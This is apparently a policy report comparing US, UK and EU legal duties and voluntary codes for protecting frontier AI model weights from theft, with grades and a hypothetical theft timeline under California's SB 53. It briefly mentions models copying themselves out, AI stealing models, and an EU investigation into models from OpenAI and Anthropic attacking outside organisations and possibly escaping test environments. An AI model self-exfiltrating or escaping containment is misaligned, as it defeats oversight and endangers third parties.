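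Executive Order 14409 does not require labs to offer early access before releasing a model, so under the grades used here the framework could be "voluntary" at most. Critics are right that a company can feel obliged to ask permission even when no law requires it, especially after seeing a rival lose access to its own market, and the framework's members may not feel free to leave. But that pressure came from export-control law, which the government could have used without the order, and one release delayed by 12 days is weak evidence of a lasting system.

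Even a full licensing system of this type would do little for lab security, because it would control the release of models. By the time a lab asks to release a model, it has been storing the weights for weeks or months, and refusing permission would not recover a copy stolen during that time. Gladstone wanted a licensing agency that could set conditions on labs much earlier. The government could still use its influence over releases to demand better security, and might be doing so in private. The public disputes over Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 were about who could use the models.

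### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of it.

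None of the four layers, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, mentions weights, theft or foreign spies. The first layer lists cybersecurity, along with biosecurity and chemical threats, as an area in which companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. It also commits companies to ensuring that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The October guidance addresses this same problem, and controls against it might incidentally make weights harder to steal.

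An auditor may not catch weak protection of model weights. The auditor assesses whether the controls a company promised are working as intended. If those controls cover only how the company's models behave, an auditor could approve all of them even if two thousand employees can copy the weights. The accord also sets no single testing method and names no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

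The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could put theft on the agenda. A shared security standard would help with one of the market failures Nevo describes, because a lab would not fall behind by paying for security if its rivals had agreed to pay for it too. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and says that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A standard for securing model weights would probably be easier to defend in court than an agreement about the pace of development. For now, the accord's rating on weight security is "none".

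The American measures that bear on lab security look like this:

| Measure | What it would protect | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance of 2024 | Any organisation's AI system, including its weights | Voluntary |
| NSA playbook | Frontier developers and their data centres | Ordered |
| Baseline practices under section 5(e) of NSPM-11 | Government agencies' AI systems | Ordered |
| Joint exercises and research under section 4(c) of NSPM-11 | Willing labs | Ordered |

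The United States therefore gets "voluntary" for written standards and "ordered" for both tests of labs' defences and joint research. The grade for standards is a little generous, because the guidance in use is not the demanding standard for labs that the proposals described. CAISI's 40 assessments would have raised the grade for testing to "voluntary", but they don't count because they did not test labs' defences.

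### The United Kingdom

The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles run from designing a system securely to disposing of its data and models when it is retired. Under the code, developers should know what assets they have and protect them, control who has access, use separate environments for development, and have their systems tested before release. Developers who let outsiders query a model should also guard against attacks through that connection, for example by limiting the rate of queries, which slows distillation.

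The government wanted the code to become an international standard, and it largely has. ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies and governments from many countries, turned it into a technical specification in spring 2025 and a full European Standard, EN 304 223, around the start of 2026. Customers can now name the standard in contracts, which gives developers a commercial reason to follow it even though no law requires it.

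Both documents set a baseline for everyone who builds or runs AI systems, from a small firm with a customer-service chatbot to Google DeepMind. A standard that a small firm can afford is unlikely to stop a determined intelligence agency. The measures are useful as a minimum, but they are probably closer to SL2 than to SL4, and they are not the state-resistant standard that Nevo wanted governments to develop.

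The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests what models can do and how well their safeguards hold up. The "security" in its name refers mainly to the dangers that AI poses to the public, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, rather than to the security of labs. Its staff know the frontier labs well, and the NCSC knows how states break into networks, so together they could run something like CBEST for labs, but no public programme does this. The UK is rated "voluntary" for standards and "none" for testing labs' defences.

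### The European Union

Labs in the EU can also use EN 304 223, as the EU recognises ETSI as one of its three official standards bodies. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, which the Commission uses to fill in the details of the AI Act, goes further than the standard on protecting weights. Companies choose whether to sign the code, so the EU's grade for written standards is "voluntary". This grade excludes the legal duties in the Act itself.

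Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required important banks and other financial firms to undergo simulated attacks based on real threats, normally at least every three years. Frontier labs face no equivalent requirement, and the AI Office has no public programme for trying to break into them, so the EU's grade for testing labs' defences is "none".

Member states are building their own expertise, but so far it is in testing models. On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to establish a German AI Security Institute. LawAI describes the decision as part of a shift towards a government that understands the capabilities, limitations and security implications of frontier models. The institute could advise German labs on protecting their weights, but it would need staff who know how to break into data centres as well as how to test models.

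## Legal duties to protect model weights in the EU and the UK

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required developers of the most capable models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure (text reproduced by activeMind.legal). Unlike advice from a national institute, this duty is legally binding. Gladstone's plan of February 2024 called for binding security rules on American labs, but it can't have prompted the EU duty because EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act two months earlier.

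### Which models, and how much security

The duty covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models that can do many kinds of task and are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, which is a tenth of the figure in the American AI Diffusion Rule. The Commission is reviewing its threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable. The duty applies wherever the weights are stored, so if OpenAI offers such a model in Paris, it has to protect a copy kept in Texas.

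The Act does not define "adequate". Recital 115, a passage in its preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duties, advises developers to consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and to secure "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". The mention of algorithms could extend protection to the research methods that Aschenbrenner thought more urgent to protect than weights. But the recital does not specify which attackers to defend against, so a lab that can stop only a criminal gang and a lab that can stop a leading intelligence agency could both claim to have adequate security. The Commission would judge those claims first, and the EU's courts could overrule it.

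It is also unclear when the duty begins. The recital calls for protection "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle", and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines start that lifecycle at the main training run. However, the duty falls on providers, broadly companies that put a model on the EU market, and a lab might train a model and never sell it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can still apply if a company uses the model internally for work essential to a product or service it provides to others.

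A lab might build the kind of model Aschenbrenner was most worried about losing, one that can do AI research by itself, and keep it in-house. The lab probably has to protect the model if it writes code for the lab's commercial products. If the model only runs experiments, the lab could argue that the duty doesn't apply because it has never put the model on the market, even though the weights would be just as valuable to a foreign state.

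The EU AI Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not models with systemic risk. A company that intends to publish such a model therefore has to guard the weights until the release date. Theft before release still matters because the thief may get a version that the company has not finished testing.

### The security commitment in the Code of Practice

The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. The Code sets out ten commitments on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Commitment 6 deals with theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Companies choose whether to sign the Code.

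A signatory first writes a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal has to reflect the current and expected capabilities of the lab's models. It has to include outsiders who do not work for a state, the lab's own insiders and "other expected threat actors". The Code does not name foreign states, so a lab has to include them only if it expects them to attack. Anthropic has warned investors that states might put pressure on its employees, so it would find it hard to justify leaving states out.

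The lab then has to meet the goal. The Code lists measures for doing so, including the following:

- **Weights.** The lab keeps a register of every device and location that holds weights, and gets an alert if someone copies them to a device it doesn't manage. It encrypts weights in storage and in transit. Where appropriate, it uses chips that also protect the weights while the model is running.
- **Access.** Only people and software that need the weights can reach them, and the lab reviews the permissions at least every six months. It also limits how fast data can leave through the software that reads the weights.
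- **Buildings.** The lab admits only necessary staff to data centres and other sensitive areas, and inspects them regularly for intruders and unauthorised devices.
- **Insiders.** The lab runs background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights or control access to them. It trains staff to recognise and report insider threats. It also isolates its models so that they can't copy themselves out, and checks training data for tampering.

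A lab can phase these measures in as a model becomes more capable. It can also replace any of them with another that achieves the same objective, provided it explains the substitution to the AI Office. Substitution is helpful for background checks, because some EU countries limit employers' access to criminal records, and a lab there could monitor staff more closely instead. The risk is that a lab will choose the cheapest measure, even if it is less effective, and justify it with a persuasive explanation.

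The Code's outside checks are weaker than its security measures. It calls for regular independent security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the lab is the first to judge whether it is. Signatories should also run frequent simulated attacks (red-teaming) on their own networks and buildings, but they can use their own staff. They should test the integrity of personnel from time to time and, where appropriate, pay outsiders who find flaws in their public-facing systems. None of these checks involves simulated attacks by an intelligence agency, which Aschenbrenner and Nevo both wanted.

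Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it submits a report to the AI Office that covers the Security Goal, every security measure and how the measures meet the goal. The report includes any outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The lab may redact passages only where a national security law requires it, so if the US government classified part of an American lab's defences, European officials might never read about them. Signatories also promise to report a serious security breach involving a model, including theft of its weights, within five days.

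Commitment 6 exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, and this exemption may become more important over time. It is mostly sensible, since thieves have little reason to steal a model that is worse than one they can download for free. But a lab's model might be worse than a free model at most tasks and much better at finding software flaws, and the exemption does not make clear how to compare the two. The Act contains no such exemption, so a lab that relied on the exemption for a dangerous model would be taking a legal risk.

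### How SL3 dropped out

The Code's third draft, of March 2025, was probably stricter than the final version. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework for companies that was apparently based on that draft. It called for security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals", and for more where a model posed greater risks. The corresponding passage in METR's August 2025 version, which followed the final Code, named types of attacker instead of SL3 (METR, 2025). The Code's drafters therefore seem to have removed SL3 as a minimum between March and July.

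When a lab reports to the AI Office, it explains how far its security follows international standards or other guidance, and the final Code still cites RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example. A lab could report that it has reached only SL2 and argue that SL2 is enough for its model, whereas under an SL3 minimum the same lab would have failed to meet the Code.

The drafters were simplifying the whole document at the time. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final version. The drafters had also dropped performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final text. They wanted measures that companies could understand and could not easily get around, but also a code that could keep up with the technology. A fixed security level helps with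 the first aim but can hinder the second.

There were good reasons to be wary of a fixed level, since RAND never meant its lists as a compliance standard and labs may do no more than a legal minimum requires. But an official can check a lab against a named level far more easily than against a goal the lab wrote for itself. Under the final text, much depends on whether the AI Office has enough security experts to tell a lab that its goal is too low.

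The attackers named in the Code are roughly those SL3 is meant to stop. A lab that carried out every listed measure would probably come close to SL3, although the Code does not require the two independent layers of security that RAND adds at that level. A lab that used all the flexibility the Code allows could end up further below SL3. The Code lacks RAND's main additions at SL4, such as hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and it is far below the SL5 that Nevo wanted governments to make possible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described this part of the Code as a minimum standard of practice, which seems fair.

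### Who signed and who refused

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Amazon also signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 6. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

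A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. Until it can rely on an official European standard, a company that does not follow the Code has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta could, for example, submit its own security policy with an independent audit. The Commission indicated in 2025 that companies outside the Code might face more requests for information, because officials would know less about what they were doing.

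A company may gain little by refusing to sign the Code. The AI Office expects companies either to have signed it or to be complying with its three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in their dealings with the EU. If he is right, the Code is becoming the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. For companies that do sign, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

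The European standard, when it comes, could restore a minimum level of security. A developer that met it would be legally presumed to have complied, so labs would have a strong incentive to follow it even if it were stricter than the Code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not penalise breaches of the duty until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty took effect. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to fix problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the duty.

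It can also impose fines. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the maximum for deficient security as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. That is well above the cost of better access controls and more guards, but far below the tens of billions of dollars that Nevo estimated for SL5 data centres. The threat of losing European customers might affect a lab's spending more than the fine.

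The Commission used its new powers within weeks, and model theft was among the first subjects it raised. Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but this must be wrong because the press had reported the requests by 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered cybersecurity and the physical protection of models. She said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the main issue was how labs reduce risks so that neither humans nor AI can steal a model.

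A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026). Most were probably not asked about security. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about security and about twenty about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. (Mondaq reports more than 30 for copyright alone, but Virkkunen's figures fit the spokesman's total better.) She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

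The AI Office called each of these a "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that companies must reply by law, and that the Commission can send a second request to a company that does not and fine it if it still refuses. Mondaq adds that false, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to fines.

Checking companies' answers is harder. The power to evaluate a model mostly helps officials find out what the model does, which doesn't show whether its weights are well protected. Mondaq also describes powers to interview people and inspect a company's premises, but these belong to the rules on AI systems, the products built on models. An inspection of ChatGPT, which is built on OpenAI's own models, might reveal something about the company's security, but it is uncertain whether officials could use such an inspection to enforce Article 55. They may learn more from staff, since the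 AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

In October the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over attacks by their models on outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had admitted that their models carried out the attacks during tests. The article raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

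If the Act did not apply to a model until the developer released it, a lab would have no European duty to protect the weights from theft during training and testing, when they may be most valuable because rivals have nothing comparable. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole lifecycle, according to Arab48. The recital and the Code support her view, but no court has ruled on it.

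In October the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies to its requests for information. Such a request does not mean that a company has broken the law. By 4 December the Commission had not announced any fine or any finding that a lab's security was inadequate.

The EU nevertheless gets the grade "binding" for a protection duty, because the duty is in force and the Commission can enforce it. The hypothetical Company B, where two thousand employees can copy the weights to a laptop, would meet a disclosure duty by describing its arrangements truthfully. Under Article 55, the Commission could judge the same arrangements inadequate, order the company to restrict access and fine it. How much protection this adds in practice will remain unknown until the Commission rejects a lab's security and explains why.

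### The United Kingdom

British law punishes people who steal model weights but does not specifically require developers to protect them. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to break into a computer. Under the National Security Act 2023, anyone who obtains trade secrets for a foreign power can go to prison for up to 14 years. A lab that left its weights on an open server would not commit either offence.

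Some general laws give labs a reason to secure their information. A company can lose trade secret protection if it takes no reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Data protection law also requires companies to secure personal data, so a lab that lost its customers' conversations could face a large fine. It is less clear whether that law covers weights, because models can sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data, and lawyers and regulators disagree about when that makes the weights personal data.

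The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen the rules for essential services such as energy, water and transport. As introduced, it would also extend them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. Companies would have to manage risks to their systems and send a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, compared with a limit of 3 per cent of turnover for breaches of Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

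The bill has no category for AI developers, but it could cover some of them because of their data centres. It applies to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. A lab with its own large British site would have to protect the systems that keep the site running, which would probably make the weights there safer. If the lab rented space instead, the duty would fall on the landlord, who would have to keep intruders out of the building but would have no say in how many of the lab's employees can copy the weights.

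Passing the bill would therefore not create the duty that Gladstone recommended, but it would let ministers bring further activities under the rules through secondary legislation, which takes much less parliamentary time than a new act. Ministers could use this power to add frontier developers if they decided that the voluntary code on AI cyber security was not enough.

A duty to protect model weights would fit more naturally in a bill on frontier AI, but the government has not introduced one. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the idea in softer terms. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his own bill in March 2025, which proposed an AI Authority and general principles that included security, but no specific rule on weights.

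| Measure | What it requires | Use by 4 December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act | Adequate security for the most capable models and their infrastructure | Requests for information, no announced finding or fine | Binding |
| Commitment 6 of the EU's Code of Practice | Security that meets a goal the lab sets | Several leading labs have signed | Voluntary |
| British law on model weights | No specific duty on developers | Nothing to enforce | None |

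The EU's duty also applies to some weights kept in the UK. Because Google offers Gemini in the EU, it has to protect any copy that Google DeepMind keeps in London. The Commission could fine Google if that copy were badly protected, whereas the UK has no specific duty on model weights for a regulator to enforce.

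## Legal duties to protect model weights in the United States

The US federal government required AI companies to report how they protected model weights before the EU required such protection. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training the most powerful models or planned to. Companies had to report who owned and held a model's weights, the "physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights", and how they protected the training run.

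The duty applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. The AI Diffusion Rule later used the 10²⁶ figure for its export control on weights. The duty rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies reported to officials in confidence, so they could describe their defences exactly without revealing them to potential thieves. But the order set no standard for those defences, so the hypothetical Company B could have complied without restricting anyone's access to its weights.

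In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No federal reporting duty on weights has replaced it, so the grade is "withdrawn". The laws that now deal with weights are state laws.

### SB 1047

California's legislature came close to requiring developers to protect model weights in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have had to protect the model against unauthorised access with reasonable technical, physical and administrative measures. These would have had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled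 group of hackers, often working for a state, that stays inside a network for a long time. The EU's Code of Practice does not mention state attackers this clearly.

"Reasonable" is about as vague as "adequate" in the EU's AI Act, and lawyers would have argued over its meaning. But a court could have found Company B's arrangements unreasonable, which makes this a protection duty. A developer would also have had 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general about a theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations.

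Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a system was used in risky settings or for critical decisions.

These objections to the bill as a whole apply less well to its security clause. A foreign state has most to gain from stealing a model that it lacks the money or chips to train, so training cost is quite a good guide to which weights need guarding, even though a small model may be as dangerous as a large one. How customers use a model also matters little to a thief who wants a copy of it.

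### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Between the two, a group of experts convened by the governor published a report on frontier AI that emphasized transparency and reporting. That emphasis may have encouraged Wiener to try again, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the main duties as publishing a safety framework, reporting on each new model, sending risk assessments to the state and reporting serious incidents.

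The rule on weights applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must describe in its framework how it approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no standard for those practices and does not specify which attackers they must stop. It omits SB 1047's requirement for reasonable protections and its mention of advanced persistent threats.

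SB 53 is still stronger than a disclosure duty, because a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which makes the framework close to an enforceable promise. If a lab's framework states that two people must approve every copy of the weights, but one engineer can copy them alone, the attorney general can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025). The company also can't make materially misleading statements about whether it follows the framework.

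SB 53 requires a lab to publish a framework and can hold it to whatever standard it sets there, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise very little. A commitment to "access controls consistent with industry practice", for example, is hard to break. A company can redact details whose disclosure would endanger its cybersecurity, as long as it describes the kind of redaction and keeps the full text for five years. The law doesn't require it to send the full text to the state, so officials may know little more than the public about how the weights are protected.

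The law's term "unreleased" weights probably covers those of a model like GPT or Claude, which customers can use but can't download, though a lawyer could argue that the company has released the model. The law's revenue test leaves out a lab that has raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model but has hardly any sales. Such a lab must still report serious incidents but need not publish anything about how it secures its weights.

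### A theft under SB 53

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue discovers on 1 March 2027 that an engineer has copied the weights of an unreleased model for a foreign intelligence service. SB 53 may require little of the company, at least at first.

- **1 March.** The company has no duty to report the theft to the state. The law counts unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and nobody has been hurt.
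- **The following weeks.** The company must still comply with its framework. If it had promised two-person approval and hadn't enforced it, it has already broken the law. If it now makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- **14 June.** The company learns that hackers used the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers and that a patient died. The theft has now arguably resulted in a death, and the company has 15 days, until 29 June, to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services.
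- **15 June.** If the company also discovered on 14 June that the incident posed an imminent risk of further deaths or serious injuries, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 15 days in this example begin 105 days after the company discovered the theft. They might never begin, because a foreign service that uses a stolen model to write malicious software has no reason to reveal which model it used, and the company could not then connect the theft with the death. A theft that lets another country catch up in AI research, which was Aschenbrenner's main fear, need not injure anyone.

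SB 1047 would have required the company to report the same theft to California's attorney general by 4 March if the theft increased the risk of a critical harm. If the company had signed the EU's Code of Practice, it would have committed to telling the AI Office by 6 March.

Federal securities law might also require earlier disclosure. Companies listed on an American stock exchange generally have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material to investors, though the US attorney general can delay disclosure on national security grounds. The rule doesn't apply to a lab with no listed shares or bonds. This section doesn't count it as a duty to protect weights, because it protects shareholders of every kind of company and doesn't require good security.

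If the federal government creates a reporting system with rules at least as strict as California's, the state can accept reports made under that system instead.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it the following year, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

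The amendments considerably weakened the act's provisions on theft. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 treated stolen weights as a reportable incident if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. It also allowed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. The final act appears to follow California in requiring a death or injury before a theft is reportable. If so, the company in the example would have to report in New York by 17 June instead of 29 June, still more than three months after the discovery.

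Illinois passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, in 2026. It requires outside audits of developers from 2028, which SB 53 does not. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, groups SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related laws in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, so SB 315 probably takes a similar approach to weights. An auditor with access to a lab's systems could find out whether one engineer acting alone can copy the weights, which no reader of a published framework could check. But if the auditor's job is to compare a lab's conduct with the lab's own framework, a lab with a vague framework will pass easily.

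RAISE and SB 315 both appear to require disclosure and to make developers' promises enforceable, as SB 53 does. RAISE is not yet binding, and SB 315 probably isn't either, because Illinois laws normally take effect the year after they pass. None of the six grades fits a law with a future start date very well, but "Ordered" is the closest until developers have to comply.

### Duties through defence contracts

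The Pentagon can impose security standards on labs through its contracts, without a new law on AI. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, has two sections on this.

Section 1512 required the Pentagon to adopt a policy within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, on the cybersecurity and governance of the AI systems and models it uses. The policy must address threats such as tampering and poisoned training data. It binds military offices, so it would affect labs mainly through extra questions from the Pentagon as a customer.

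Section 1513 could bind labs directly. It requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, including model weights and source code as well as finished systems. The framework must address risks from staff, suppliers, tampering and theft, and build on existing schemes for contractors, such as the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification programme. The Pentagon can then change its procurement rules to require companies that develop, store or host AI for it to follow the framework.

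The effect on a lab would depend on how the Pentagon drafts the contract clause. A clause that protects the weights wherever the contractor keeps them would improve the lab's security for every customer, because they all use the same weights. It would amount to a duty to protect the weights, although a lab could avoid it by giving up defence work. A clause that covers only the copy delivered to the military would not improve security at the lab's own data centres.

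The act required a progress report to Congress on the framework by June 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have issued a contract rule under section 1513 by 4 December, so the grade is "ordered".

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 was still unfinished on that date. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June and the Senate committee approved its own on 12 June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. On 14 July, a Senate motion to begin debate, which needed 60 votes, failed by 50 votes to 46 because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's cost. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues wrote that lawmakers were still circulating language on chip exports for the final version.

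The House bill contains an AI incident reporting programme, which MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes as covering problems with AI systems across the Defense Department. The programme might record a theft of model weights from a military network, but it would not clearly apply to a theft from a lab's commercial cluster. Negotiators could also add a provision closer to S. 5601, the bill on insider threats at large AI contractors, but they have little time left.

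### The FRONTIER Act

Of the federal bills on AI labs, the FRONTIER Act would do the most to protect model weights. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which they later split into 11 bills. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) takes much of its wording from SB 53, but several changes make the rules on theft considerably tougher.

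| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must deal with weight security | Developers of models costing over $100 million | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same as SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Security required | Reasonable protection, including against sophisticated attackers | Whatever the company's framework promises | Whatever the company's framework promises | The company's framework, subject to federal minimum requirements |
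| When a theft is reportable | If it increases the risk of critical harm | If it causes death or injury | Apparently the same as SB 53 | Always |
| Time to report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

The bill refers to "nonpublic" weights, so it clearly covers models that customers can use but not download. Its spending test would include many of the well-funded labs that SB 53 misses. Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to report unauthorised access to weights, and the 72 hours would start once it had good reason to believe a theft had happened. The company in the example would have to tell the Commerce Department by 4 March, while there was still a chance to warn other labs about the same intelligence service.

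The most important difference is that a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would have 180 days to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for the frameworks, including the part on weights. The bill would allow these regulations to require labs to be able to resist the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, which would create a protection duty because labs must comply with their frameworks. It would also allow regulations that only list topics to cover, such as encryption and access controls, which would create another disclosure duty.

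Large developers would pay for an annual independent audit of whether they had followed their frameworks, and the auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted documents. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary to assess whether the framework itself was adequate. This organisation would report at least every six months, and could find a developer's security inadequate even if the developer had fully followed its framework.

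But the verifier would consider security against theft only as part of judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as large-scale deaths, injuries or property damage from something the model does. A useful model could therefore pass despite mediocre protection of its weights. If a rival state got the model, the strategic loss wouldn't count unless the state then used it to cause that kind of harm. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, so both texts treat theft mainly as one route to an accident or attack.

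Developers would have to send the Under Secretary unredacted copies of any published documents they had redacted. Federal officials would then know far more about labs' security than California's do, but the Commerce Department would have to guard descriptions of many labs' defences, all held in one place.

The bill has not reached a vote. It was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, one of the bill's sponsors wanted a committee to take it up in September with new language on containing AI models. By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, and called the process "frustratingly slow," according to *11 AI Bills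 Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

After Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She released a summary on 19 November but not the full text. The existing bill will lapse on 3 January, so she would have to introduce the new one in the next Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) points out that divided government makes the timing of any law uncertain in that Congress.

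### Two narrower bills

The American AI Security Act would do little directly to protect model weights. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. It would make the voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 compulsory. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it for 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to test for dangerous abilities in hacking or in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model without them if the government missed its deadline.

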